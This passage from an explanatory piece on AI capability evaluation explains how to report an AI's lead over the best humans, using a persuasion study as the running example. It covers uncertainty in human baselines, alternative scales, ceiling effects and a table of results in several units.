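Those details fix the population and the conditions. To measure a distance past the best human, the evaluator should also report how uncertain the best human's result is, because small errors in it can change the measurement substantially. In the persuasion study, the AI's lead over elite debaters has a confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. If its lead over laypeople stays at 8.2 points, the gap multiple is 0.6 at the low end of that interval and 2.9 at the high end.

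The report should also give the scale, at least one defensible alternative, such as the logarithm, and how much higher the score could have gone. The persuasion study shows a possible ceiling on scores. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, who had less room to move.

Finally, the evaluator should give the result in several units. For the persuasion study, such a report might look like this:

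| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Lead over elite debaters | 4.6 percentage points (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Effect relative to elite debaters | 1.6 times |
| Rarity among tournament-selected laypeople | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 would do as well |
| Gap multiple, with elite debaters as the best humans | 1.3 |
| Gap multiple, with coached debaters as the best humans | 0.8 |
| Lead over coached debaters at human speed and length | 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6) |

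A reader interested in elections could use the first row, and one interested in the quality of the AI's arguments could use the last. Neither could get that information from the figure "1.3 gaps beyond the best human" alone.

When a task has no human result to report, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to explain why a human comparison is not appropriate or feasible and to give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models. For an open problem, the evaluator can also report how long people had been trying to solve it, as a lower limit on its difficulty.
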